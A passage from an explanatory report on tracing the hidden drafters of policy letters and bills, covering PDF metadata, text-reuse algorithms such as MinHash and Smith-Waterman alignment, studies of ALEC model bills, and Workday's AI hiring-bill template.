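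No study seems to have measured how often consultation submissions keep usable metadata. The closest evidence is Adhatarao and Lauradoux's survey of 39,664 PDFs from 75 security agencies in 47 countries. About 33% of the files revealed an individual's name in their metadata, and 76% revealed the software that produced them. Only 4% had an author's name in the visible text. About 24% had no ordinary metadata left, though nearly two-thirds of these still revealed something, such as traces of the software.

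Even the US National Security Agency, which publishes guidance on cleaning PDFs, had left complete metadata in 45 of the 82 files that Adhatarao and Lauradoux downloaded from its site. If security agencies are this careless, trade associations probably are too. But the 33% figure does not measure accuracy, because the researchers had no independent record of who wrote the files. They also had no way to detect decoys, so they assumed the metadata was genuine.

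People trying to stay anonymous leave fewer names in their files. Adhatarao and Lauradoux cite an earlier test in which Tuomas Aura and co-authors examined 43 papers submitted anonymously to a conference. Three files (7%) revealed their authors, one through a metadata field and two through data inside images. A hidden drafter is presumably more careful than a security agency's press office but less careful than an academic told to remove every trace.

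These rates show that an empty field is weak evidence against a hidden drafter. Suppose that one coalition letter in five has a hidden drafter, that the drafter's name appears in the file properties in a third of those cases, and that an outsider's name never appears there by mistake. Among letters with no outsider's name in the properties, about 14% would still have a hidden drafter. If the name appears in only 7% of letters with a hidden drafter, the figure is 19%, barely below the initial 20%. An investigator who finds nothing in the properties should therefore keep the organisation on the list of candidates and move on to the text.

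## Finding copied passages

When a file's properties are empty or ambiguous, the next step is to check whether the letter shares wording with anything a candidate author wrote. Text reuse is probably the most persuasive kind of text evidence, because anyone can compare the two passages side by side. Software is needed only to find the passages, and the available methods are good at different things.

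### Counting shared word sequences

Here are two invented sentences, the first from a trade association's blog post and the second from a coalition letter:

- A licensing rule would stop small developers from releasing open models.
- A licensing rule would prevent small developers from releasing open models.

Each sentence has 11 words and therefore nine overlapping three-word sequences, starting with "a licensing rule" and "licensing rule would". The word "stop" is in three of them. Changing it to "prevent" breaks those three and leaves six in common. Jaccard similarity is the number of shared sequences divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts together:

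$$J = \frac{6}{6+3+3} = 0.5$$

Changing one word in 11 has halved the score.

Calculating this for every pair of documents in a large collection is slow. The 13,698 AI comments that Tran and colleagues started with form about 94 million pairs. MinHash, a technique from the 1990s for finding duplicate web pages, estimates the same figure much more cheaply:

1. A hash function turns each three-word sequence into an effectively random number, which is always the same for the same sequence.
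2. The software keeps only the smallest number from each document.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that each document ends up with a list of 100 numbers.
4. The share of positions at which two lists agree is an estimate of the Jaccard similarity.

In the invented pair, each hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the 12 distinct sequences. If that sequence is one of the six the sentences share, both sentences keep the same number. Otherwise they keep different ones. The chance of agreement is therefore 6/12, the pair's Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions, the estimate is usually within 0.1 of the true value.

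Banding avoids comparing most pairs at all. The software splits each list into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, and examines a pair only if all the numbers in at least one band agree. One band agrees completely with probability $s^r$, where $s$ is the similarity, so the chance of examining the pair is

$$P = 1-(1-s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of five numbers each, the probability that banding selects a pair for comparison is about 0.975 at similarity 0.7 and about 0.05 at similarity 0.3. For the invented pair, at similarity 0.5, it is only 0.47, so banding would miss this obvious copy more often than not.

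Many ready-made settings are stricter still because they are meant to remove duplicates from AI training data. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight, then keeps only pairs with an estimated similarity above 0.8. Those bands would catch a pair with a similarity of 0.5 about 5% of the time. Someone looking for adapted passages might use 33 bands of three, which would catch 99% of such pairs but also 60% of pairs at 0.3, leaving many more to check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that checking the accepted pairs exactly removes false matches but can't recover near-duplicates that banding missed.

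An investigator with one letter and a few hundred reference texts doesn't need any of this and can compare everything directly.

### Aligning one passage in a long document

Jaccard similarity works badly when only part of a document is borrowed. If a 3,000-word letter and a 5,000-word company submission share only one 100-word paragraph, they have 98 three-word sequences in common out of about 7,900, a similarity of 0.012. Two unrelated documents on the same subject could easily score that high.

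Smith-Waterman local alignment finds the best-matching stretch anywhere in two documents and ignores the rest. Biologists developed it to compare genetic sequences. One simple scoring scheme gives +2 for a matching word, −1 for a mismatch and −1 for a gap (a word in one text with no counterpart in the other).

The algorithm fills in a table with one text down the side and the other across the top. Each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends at that pair of words. It is the largest of four values: the cell diagonally above and to the left plus 2 or minus 1, the cell above minus 1, the cell to the left minus 1, or zero. Here is the table for the middle of the invented sentences:

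| | would | prevent | small | developers | from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| would | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| small | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| developers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| from | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

The best alignment runs down the diagonal, with scores of 2, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and loses one point for pairing "stop" with "prevent". To recover the passage, the software starts at the highest-scoring cell and traces back until it reaches a zero. The full sentences score 19, only three points less than identical sentences would, although the same substitution halved the Jaccard similarity.

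The method is local because the score can't fall below zero. A new alignment can therefore start at any point, however many unrelated words come before the copied paragraph. The 100-word paragraph scores 200 whether the letter around it has 300 words or 30,000.

### Fuzzy sentence matching and cosine similarity

Fuzzy sentence matching compares each sentence in one document with each sentence in the other and counts the edits needed to turn one into the other. The invented pair needs one substitution in 11 words, so its similarity is 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The results are easy to read because they come as pairs of whole sentences. But splitting a long sentence in two, or joining two short ones, lowers the score a good deal even when few words change.

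Cosine similarity ignores word order. It treats each text as a list of word counts and measures the angle between the two lists:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the number of times word $i$ occurs in each text. The invented sentences share 10 of their 11 words, each used once, so the result is $10/(\sqrt{11}\sqrt{11})$, again 0.91. But cosine similarity ignores word order, so a text compared with any reordering of its own words would score 1. It is useful for quickly finding documents on the same subject, but a high score is poor evidence of copying.

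### Tests on legislation

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, checked local alignment against human judgement. They wanted to know which earlier bills had supplied the provisions of the 2010 US health reform law. They split 28,891 bill versions into sections, which gave 7.2 billion possible pairs. They then discarded any ten-word sequence that occurred more than 100 times, kept only the pairs that shared at least five of the remaining sequences, and aligned those 1.6 million pairs.

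Three people then labelled 3,400 of the alignments by whether the two passages contained the same policy idea. With standard legal language filtered out, a cutoff score of 1,046 found 97.3% of the shared ideas (recall), and 65% of the alignments it flagged were correct (precision). Wilkerson and colleagues gave two points for each matching character, so an unbroken match needs about 520 characters, or very roughly 85 words, to reach the cutoff.

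Most of the false positives were standard language that the filter had missed. The method misses very little, but about a third of the passages it flags are false positives, so it is useful for screening as long as someone reads everything it flags. The labels recorded whether passages shared ideas, not whether they shared an author, so 65% isn't the chance that one organisation wrote both passages.

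The *Legislative Influence Detector (LID)*, built by fellows of the Data Science for Social Good (DSSG) programme, is the closest design to what an investigator needs. It compares US state bills with each other and with 2,400 model bills, which are template laws that outside groups write for legislators to introduce. Aligning everything could have taken thousands of years of computing time, so a search engine first picks the 100 documents most similar to the one being checked, and the Smith-Waterman algorithm aligns only those. According to *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), a search that takes days by hand takes seconds with the tool.

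DSSG's method first uses a search engine to compare whole documents, then aligns the text of the top 100 results. DSSG argues that alignment will find a lobbyist's single page in a 900-page bill, where whole-document comparison would struggle. That is true of alignment, but the search can still miss the right document, and anything ranked outside the top 100 is never aligned. With a few hundred reference texts, it is safer to skip the search and align them all.

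Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used a similar design on 500,000 state bills, with a longer list of 500 candidates for each bill. They tried different list lengths and found that fewer than 500 bills ever had a substantial score, so a list of that size probably loses little. They then tested whether the alignment scores behaved as a measure of policy similarity should:

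- They checked whether high scores picked out bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed in the same subject table. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.17 for alignment, 0.15 for cosine similarity and 0.06 for guessing.
- They compared pairs of states. Where earlier research had found that one state tended to adopt the other's policies, the expected total score was 46% higher.
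- They compared the ideology of the bills' sponsors. Ideological closeness made almost no difference to the median score but a clear difference to the highest ones.

The first result looks poor largely because two bills on the same subject often share no text, so most of the pairs that alignment "missed" contained nothing to find. Precision was very high for scores above 100, but recall was low, so Linder and colleagues advise concentrating on the highest-scoring pairs. None of the three tests involved a known drafter, so they support using alignment to find similar provisions but don't give an error rate for accusations of hidden authorship.

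### A test on consultation responses

In *Exploring Information Exchange among Interest Groups*, Pagliari and Young (2020) applied the same algorithm to documents much closer to AI policy submissions. They collected 4,222 comments by organisations on European Commission initiatives from 2016 to 2019. They used MinHash to find promising pairs of sentences within each consultation, aligned those pairs, and then dropped any sentence that shared ten or more consecutive words with the Commission's own documents.

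About 10% of the responses shared substantial text with another organisation's response to the same consultation. In one case, the Austrian Federal Economic Chamber and an Austrian insurance association filed separate letters with several nearly identical paragraphs. One letter had "The Austrian insurance industry welcomes" where the other had "The industry welcomes".

Organisations with more links to associations were more likely to share text. This fits the idea that trade associations pass drafts to their members.

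As a check, Pagliari and Young compared responses to different consultations, where coordination was unlikely. They found only 0.03% as many matches, nearly all from organisations repeating themselves. This is good evidence that long matches seldom arise by accident, but weaker evidence that they don't come from a shared public source, since letters about car batteries and letters about insurance wouldn't quote the same fact sheet. A control set of letters from the same docket, on the same side, is a stricter test.

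### Choices that decide the result

Pagliari and Young show how much depends on the minimum length of a match. Each row below gives the number of links between respondents that they found under a different rule:

| Reused words needed in a sentence | Sentences needed | Links found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No minimum | 37,566 |
| 10 | 2 | 26,202 |
| 15 | 5 | 14,174 |
| 20 | 10 | 11,325 |

The study's main results required ten sentences with at least 15 reused words each, or an equivalent score. Under that rule, non-business groups were significantly more likely than businesses to share text, but the difference was not statistically significant under a looser rule. The strict rule would also miss a letter with one copied paragraph of six sentences, which may be what an investigator is looking for.

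Length alone is an unreliable guide to whether a match matters. One 14-word match was a remark about having "a number of suggestions on how to improve the text", which any two lobbyists could write independently. A six-word match containing an odd statistic would matter more.

An investigator can use the control set to choose a cutoff for the whole investigation. The investigator aligns each control document with the candidate's reference texts, notes its best score, and checks whether the disputed letter scores higher than every control. The controls need to be about as long as the letter, because a longer document has more chances of producing a high score by accident.

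Common phrases need separate treatment. Linder and colleagues align an Alaska bill with a North Carolina one, both of which propose a "compact for a balanced budget". Thirteen words match, but eight of them are legal formula such as "is amended by adding". Wilkerson and colleagues trained software on hand-labelled examples to remove such language altogether. Linder and colleagues instead reduce a score according to how ordinary its wording is:

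$$S^* = S\,(1-\bar{c})$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity between the matched text and 1,000 other matches chosen at random. A raw score of 200 becomes 160 if the average is 0.2, and 60 if it is 0.7. This adjustment needs no hand-labelling and avoids a sharp line between standard language and everything else.

A simpler version for a docket is to count how many control documents contain each matched passage and give less weight to the common ones. If the controls include undetected members of the same campaign, the template's sentences will look like stock phrases, so the passages with the lowest weights are worth reading before they are discarded.

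### Which way the text travelled

All these measures are symmetrical, so a match between a letter and a company's submission doesn't show which was the source. Pagliari and Young could not separate sources from recipients, and list several explanations for a match. One group may have supplied text to the other, the two may have written it together, or both may have taken it from a third party such as a trade association.

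Dates can help show who copied whom. If the company's passage was public before anyone drafted the letter, the company can't have copied it from the letter. If the letter appeared first, the company may still have written the passage, because it can write a template in March, send it round in April and publish its own version in June. Submissions to the same consultation often arrive within days of the deadline, so their order is almost no help in working out who copied whom.

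Wilkerson and colleagues had an unusually favourable case for arguing that a law had borrowed from other bills. The bill that became the health law dealt with mortgages for service members until the Senate replaced its entire text, so it had no earlier health provisions for others to copy. Most laws circulate for months before they pass, and other legislators can borrow from them in the meantime. Outside statements can also help show who copied whom. The law's provision on breastfeeding breaks at work matched two earlier identical bills, and Representative Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored one of them, said on her website that the provision was hers.

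Unusual errors can reveal more about copying than dates do. A shared misspelling suggests that copying occurred, but an error in one document that the other explains also suggests which was copied. For example, a coalition letter might refer readers to "the costs in section 4" when it has no section 4, while a trade association's submission has one with a table of costs. The letter almost certainly took the sentence from that submission or from an earlier version of it. A sentence that breaks off where the other document has a page break also suggests the direction of copying.

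Successive drafts are even better evidence, if someone will release them. If a letter's first draft shares 40 sentences with a company's paper, the second 30 and the final version 22, the letter probably started from the company's text and the signatories removed or reworded some of it. If the numbers rise instead, the company's wording came in during editing, and the company may have commented on the letter rather than drafted it.

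When several documents share text and none is an obvious source, an investigator may be able to reconstruct the template. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (Burgess, Giraudy and Adar) describes LobbyBack, a system that groups bills with overlapping passages and generates a standard version of the shared text. An investigator could do the same with a group of letters, then compare the reconstruction with texts by each candidate author. Even if one matched closely, the investigator would still need to know when it was written, because the candidate might have been another recipient of the template.

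### What rewriting does to each measure

DSSG concedes that its tool misses bills rewritten to avoid detection, though it points out that drafters would have to rewrite the text every time. That took real effort when people did it themselves, but a language model can now produce ten versions of a letter in a minute.

Three more or less altered versions of the invented blog sentence show how quickly the measures fail:

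- One word changed: "A licensing rule would prevent small developers from releasing open models."
- Reordered: "Small developers would stop releasing open models under a licensing rule."
- Paraphrased: "Permit requirements could keep start-ups from publishing their weights."

| Version | Jaccard | Alignment (maximum 22) | Fuzzy match | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word changed | 0.50 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
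| Reordered | 0.13 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Paraphrased | 0 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Only cosine similarity survives the reordering, and nothing survives the paraphrase, in which the one remaining shared word is "from".

A modest fix is to penalise synonyms less. Furnas's *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment* scores each mismatch by how similar the two words are in meaning. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model learns so that words or passages with related meanings have similar lists. If "stop" and "prevent" had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the mismatch would earn 0.6 points instead of losing one.

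Furnas tried this on tweets by members of Congress and their challengers, and it raised the scores of pairs such as two differently worded thank-you messages for Armed Forces Day. That example also shows the drawback, because politicians can thank soldiers on the same day without coordinating. He also warns that swapping "shall" for "may" in legislation changes the meaning completely, so exact matching may be better there.

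Comparing embeddings of whole passages can find paraphrased text that word matching misses. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text analysis, tested this on scientific papers containing paragraphs that language models had paraphrased from other papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an older word-sequence method found only 5–8% of the borrowed material, depending on the measure. The best embedding method found 82–83%, but only 45–58% of what it flagged was actually borrowed.

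On an older plagiarism collection, the order partly reversed. The word-sequence method found less of the copying than the embedding method (24–35% against 42–45%), but 93–99% of what it flagged was correct, compared with 44–71% for the embedding method. Some of the embedding method's errors came from comparing whole paragraphs, which didn't suit the older data. It still seems wise to run both kinds of method and treat their results differently. A long word-for-word match is itself evidence of copying, while an embedding match is mostly a reason to read the two passages. The embedding method would probably be less precise in a policy docket, where dozens of people make the same argument independently.

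The 2026 competition's task was more like an investigator's. Language models merged two to four scientific papers into a new one, and competitors had to find the originals among 100,000. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best system placed 85% of the originals in its top 10 results and 96% in its top 100. It combined a word-based search with embeddings and searched for one sentence at a time, which worked better than using longer passages.

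These figures are impressive, but the test was easier than a real case. The organisers had selected papers that kept recoverable traces of their sources, and the true sources were always in the collection. A search for a hidden drafter will return a top ten even when the drafter isn't on the candidate list.

The organisers also noticed that language models rarely change numbers when they paraphrase, because they treat numbers as hard facts. A rewritten letter may therefore keep the drafter's statistics even when the wording has changed. If a letter puts the cost of an audit at, say, $47,300, that number is worth searching for in every reference text. If the figure comes from a well-known study, the control set should contain it too.

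## What copied text has shown about model bills, including AI bills

Much of the evidence about copied policy text comes from model bills in US state legislatures. Journalists and political scientists obtained large collections of templates, some of them leaked, and compared them with hundreds of thousands of bills. One leaked template, from the software company Workday, was about AI.

### The copied-bill investigation

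USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, spent two years looking for legislation that lawmakers had copied from model bills. They searched nearly a million bills from Congress and the 50 states, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. A dozen reporters collected just over 2,100 model bills from interest groups' websites, news coverage and interviews. The list was far from complete, because many groups don't publish theirs.

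Comparing every model bill with every bill in full would have taken too much computing. According to the Center for Public Integrity, the software scored a pair only if the two texts had a keyword in common, such as "guns", and shared at least one run of six words. The score, out of 100, depended on the length of the longest shared run, how many shared runs had at least five words, and how many had at least ten.

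The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or higher. They found at least 10,000 in eight years, and more than 2,100 of these became law. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores probably came from model bills too, but had kept less of the text. A lower cutoff could therefore double the total.

Ten thousand bills is about 1% of those searched, and 20,000 is about 2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the software could not find copies of model bills that the reporters didn't have, or bills that reworded a model's ideas. The published method does not include an error rate. Accidental matches must be rare at a score of 80, so the more likely mistake is crediting one group with text that several groups use.

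The interviews may be more useful than the count for anyone interested in coalition letters. Reporters spoke to more than 50 sponsors of copied bills, and half knew they had sponsored a model bill. Twenty either didn't know where the bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Five insisted the bill was their own work, although several passages in each matched a model almost word for word.

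Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania state representative, had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other state legislator. He said he had no way of knowing they were copied, because members there recruit co-sponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and its author. After seeing the list, he said he would reconsider his support for two of the bills. Most of the sponsors interviewed defended copying or had no opinion.

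More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, but liberal groups write model bills too. Allison Anderman of the Giffords Law Center, which campaigns for gun control, told the reporters that "this is how all laws are written".

### Studies of ALEC's models

The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where conservative state legislators and companies work on them together. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) compared nearly 1,000 leaked ALEC proposals with state bills from 1995 to 2013, using software trained to recognise bills that shared either a proposal's concepts or its specific language. They estimate that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills (about 0.8% of all those introduced) and 1,573 enacted bills (about 0.7% of all those enacted) from the proposals.

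About 15% of the ALEC-derived bills became law, and the rounded figures imply a rate of 15–20% for state bills in general. An ALEC origin doesn't seem to have improved a bill's chances, at least in this simple comparison.

*ALEC & State Legislation* (Jackman, 2013) points out that ALEC based many of its models on existing state bills, so calling a state bill "derived" from an ALEC model can get the direction of copying wrong. ALEC's model on immigration enforcement had already passed in Arizona. Jackman notes that its model on disclosing fracking chemicals was first written and passed in Texas, and also that the New York Times had identified ExxonMobil as the model's author. Both could be true if ExxonMobil helped write the Texas law. Someone other than ALEC may therefore have written a model that carries ALEC's name.

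Oklahoma's 2011 law on the use of force in self-defence is an example of how one state's text can reach another through a model bill. Florida passed such a law in early 2005, and ALEC then promoted a model bill. Using cosine similarity, *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) scored Oklahoma's law at 0.948 against ALEC's model. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2018), which covered 12 policies, scored it at 0.88 against Florida's law. If both studies prepared the texts in the same way, Oklahoma's immediate source was more likely ALEC than Florida.

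The later study compared each of nearly 400 laws with the most similar law that another state had already passed. Where an interest group had circulated a model bill, the similarity was about nine points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect is clear across the whole set, but the average similarity was already 63 because laws on the same subject use the same words. A score of 72 for a single law would therefore be almost no evidence that a template existed.

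The legislature's resources made a bigger difference. Jansa and colleagues predicted a score about 21 points lower in California, whose legislature ranks highest on pay, staff and session length combined, than in New Hampshire, whose legislature ranks lowest. They suspected that staff funding was the main reason, though this result did not hold up in a second statistical model. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, found that lawmakers relied on ALEC's bills when they lacked the time and resources to write their own, especially if they were already sympathetic to business. Small organisations without policy staff are in a comparable position when a trade association offers them a finished letter, but nobody has tested whether they behave the same way.

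Researchers disagree about which legislators use model bills. Hertel-Fernandez found that less experienced legislators are more likely to use them. The political scientist Mary Kroeger, who wrote *Ghostwriting Legislation* (2026), found that legislators who are more conservative or have more experience and resources are more likely to introduce ALEC bills. Both findings could be true if legislatures with few staff copy more but their established members introduce most of the copies, though this is only a guess.

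Kroeger also co-wrote the main argument against treating model bills as the usual way of making state law. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (Kroeger, Callaghan and Karch, 2022) compared more than 2,400 state bills that challenged national policies with over 1,000 model bills. It found that lawmakers were more likely to write the text internally or take it from another state than to use a model. This is a useful check on the headline figure of 10,000, but the study covers only 12 national policies, and a bill taken from another state can still contain text from a model.

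### Workday's template for AI bills

In March 2024, *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, reported on a model bill marked "confidential". Workday sells human-resources software, including AI hiring tools, to more than half of the Fortune 500. The article identified bills in six states with language closely resembling central parts of the model bill. Legislators had introduced them within six weeks: in New York and Washington on 8 January, Connecticut and Rhode Island on 7 February, Illinois on 8 February and California on 15 February.

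The most important clause in the template covered an automated decision tool only if someone had developed and marketed it, or modified it, specifically to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. All six bills had a version of this clause. An employer could avoid the law's duties by saying that its managers make the final choice and the software only advises them.

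Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, called the requirement "a loophole that swallows the entire law". In testimony on a bill with the same wording, Scherer (2024) asked legislators to delete the requirement, saying it was inconsistent with existing civil-rights law. Hayley Tsukayama of EFF said that an employer claiming the exemption would not have to tell workers about the tool.

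Workday defended the clause by arguing that the law should distinguish between decisions that AI controls and decisions where an informed person uses AI's output, stays in control and is accountable. That distinction is sensible in principle. Critics mostly object to who applies it, because the bills let companies carry out the required impact assessments themselves, with no independent audit. Workday called such assessments a "tried and tested tool".

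The company's role was partly public. Chandler Morse, a Workday vice president, told Maryland legislators in October 2023 that he was in active discussions in at least five state capitals. When Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan announced the California bill, her press release quoted him as "pleased to have contributed to its development". But *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), the official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill "author-sponsored", which in California means it has no outside sponsor. That label can be correct even when a company supplied some of the wording, so it is poor evidence about who drafted a bill.

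How the clause reached each state is less clear than the matching text suggests. In Connecticut, Senator James Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill, and that key language in his bill was nearly identical to it. In Washington, Representative Clyde Shavers said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. With Morse's remark about California, these statements establish contact in three of the six states. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois.

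That denial is compatible with the matches, because legislators also pass text to one another. Maroney convened a multistate working group of legislators on AI. An earlier version of the group had helped spread his privacy law, which other states copied. On 1 March 2024, a Workday executive gave the AI group a presentation on the company's approach. All six bills had already been introduced, so the presentation can't explain them, but members could have exchanged drafts earlier. Shavers said he had spoken to a California legislator with a similar bill. According to Consumer Reports' *Connecticut's landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate*, several states introduced bills based on Connecticut's.

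The key phrase also had a public source. An earlier bill by Bauer-Kahan covered tools that make consequential decisions or are "a controlling factor" in making them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023). The committee analysed a version from March 2023, nine months before the New York and Washington bills. A legislative aide in Illinois could have found the phrase in that bill without having heard of Workday. Workday may also have suggested the phrase for the 2023 bill, or taken it from there.

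In Maryland, by contrast, Workday's vice president testified, but nobody had introduced a bill by the time of the report. Counting Workday's contacts would have added Maryland to the list, which included Rhode Island and Illinois because their bills had matching text.

### The ACLU and Brown University test

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University's Center for Tech Responsibility later checked The Record's findings with software. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,804 state and federal bills about AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. The researchers compared the bills with three templates by fuzzy-matching sentences of at least ten words. A bill counted as "highly similar" if at least ten of a template's sentences matched it at 80% or more.

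The other two templates were the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law released in December 2023, and the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which ALEC finalised in August 2024.

| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Where the similar bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
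| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each, Washington 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The result for Workday largely replicated The Record's list, except that the software missed Connecticut's SB 2 and added Oklahoma's HB 3835. This is good support for The Record's claim that the texts match, since a fixed rule applied to 1,804 bills picked out nearly the same states as journalists who were reading for the clause. It does not show how the match came about.

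Seven of the matching bills are from 2023, before The Record published Workday's template and mostly before the Lawyers' Committee released its own. Pham and colleagues say they can't explain the three early Workday matches. The bills may have influenced the template, or Workday may have shared it privately. For both templates, amendments may also have added the matching sentences later, because the study used only the latest version of each bill but dated it by the year it was introduced. ALEC's two matches from 2024 could also have preceded its model, because most state legislatures finish their sessions before August.

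The AI Civil Rights Act, a US Senate bill from September 2024, is a useful check on the method because its source is known. The Lawyers' Committee had published its template and endorsed the bill. The software matched the two documents almost sentence for sentence and in the same order, except for a title on data security that the Senate bill had left out. An investigator could use a declared case like this to see what copying looks like before testing a disputed document.

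The ACLU, which paid for the report, is not neutral. It endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, and one of its lawyers had criticised Workday's model in The Record. This doesn't seem to have distorted the counts. Under the same rule for all three templates, more bills resembled the Lawyers' Committee's text than Workday's. But the three totals aren't strictly comparable, because a longer template has more sentences that might match, and the Lawyers' Committee's is the longest.

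The ACLU's position matters more for explaining why Workday matches fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that media coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed. That is plausible, but the numbers are tiny, and legislators may instead have moved to newer wording.

*Model Legislation on AI in the Workplace*, posted in April 2026 by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a labour union, gives a larger count. It lists "Workday Bills" in at least 11 states, a figure from an October 2024 CDT presentation. The list adds Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Vermont and Virginia to the six states in the ACLU and Brown study. It doesn't name the bills or say how similar a bill had to be, so the two counts may measure different things. CWA opposes these bills and recommends model legislation from union and consumer groups. Its list includes Oklahoma,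 which suggests that the software's addition was a real match that The Record had missed.

### How the software missed Connecticut

The Connecticut bill is a surprising one to miss, because its sponsor had acknowledged receiving the template and using similar words. The first of two likely reasons is the rule requiring at least ten matching sentences. A bill that copied only the definition of a covered tool would have only one match, however much that sentence narrowed the law.

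The second is that the clause changed while the legislature was considering the bill:

| Text | Systems or tools covered |
|---|---|
| Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024) | Those specifically developed and marketed, or specifically modified, to make a consequential decision or be "a controlling factor" in it |
| Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 2* (2024) | The same, but with "intentionally and substantially modified" |
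| SB 2 by 25 April 2024, as summarised by FPF (2024), a privacy think tank | The test is a "substantial factor": one that assists in making the decision and could alter its outcome |

The Record reported on an early version of the bill, while the ACLU and Brown study used the latest one. The controlling-factor test had probably been removed by then, so even a search for that clause alone would have failed. Pham and colleagues also trimmed bills of more than 5,000 words to the passages around their keywords. This might have removed some matching sentences, but it seems a less likely cause, since "artificial intelligence" was a keyword and the bill uses the term constantly.

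The obvious remedy is to keep every version of a document and to search separately for the few clauses that decide what it does. An investigator should choose those clauses before seeing any matches, by asking a specialist which words change who is covered. But a single matching clause is weaker evidence of a common source than ten matching sentences. Most opioid bills, for example, contain the same standard definition of opioids, according to the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on "Copycat Legislation," from Abortion to Critical Race Theory*. The ten-sentence rule protects against such false positives. A clause search is better for finding leads, and each lead needs other evidence, such as Maroney's account of how he received the model.

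A person also needs to check for small changes in wording. Workday's template referred to "the controlling factor", while the first version of Connecticut's bill referred to "a controlling factor". Changing that one word might extend the bill to tools that share control of a decision with something else, but it would barely change a similarity score.

The law that Connecticut eventually passed does not include the clause. LexisNexis' *AI's Impact on Workplace Remains Focus for State Legislators* reports that SB 5, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, covers employers who use automated tools as a "substantial factor" in employment decisions. Finding a company's text in a bill shows where a draft may have started, but the legislature can still remove that text.

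### Searching without the template

All of the counts above began with known templates. The newspapers had 2,100 of them, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin had ALEC's leaked files, and The Record had Workday's confidential draft. This makes detection much easier, since the software only has to find copies of a given text.

The Center for Public Integrity ran a separate analysis that began with identical phrases in the bills themselves. It found tens of thousands of bills with shared language, but traced the origins of that language in only dozens of them. After software finds repeated wording, reporters still have to identify who wrote it.

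The template for a coalition letter is usually missing, and may have existed only as an attachment to an email inviting organisations to sign. When a model bill spreads, each state produces its own copy, and the repetition suggests a shared source. A coalition letter is a single document even if it has 50 signatories, so unless the drafter reused the text elsewhere, it can be compared only with what the possible drafters have published.

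Those reference texts are a weaker substitute. If The Record had never obtained Workday's draft and had searched the company's public statements instead, it might have found the phrase "controlling factor", which Workday's spokesperson used when defending the clause. But that two-word phrase also appeared in a public California bill, so finding it would not have supported the story.

Failure to find a template is also weak evidence that none existed. Six of the 12 policies that Jansa and colleagues studied had no known model bill. They searched the web, read media coverage and, in one case, contacted a lobbyist to confirm a suspicion. They still say they can't be certain, because some groups deliberately keep their models private.

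The numerical thresholds don't carry over to letters either. Ten matching sentences are a small part of a 40-page bill but could be a third of a two-page letter. Using control letters to set the cutoff avoids this problem.

A policy can share text with a known template without hiding who wrote it. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) found text from a public guidance template by TeachAI, an education initiative, in the AI guidance for schools in West Virginia and Utah. The study counted shared phrases of five, eight and ten words and stated that these counts don't show which document influenced the other. TeachAI offers its template for others to adapt, and whether an adaptation hides its authorship depends on whether the state acknowledges the source.

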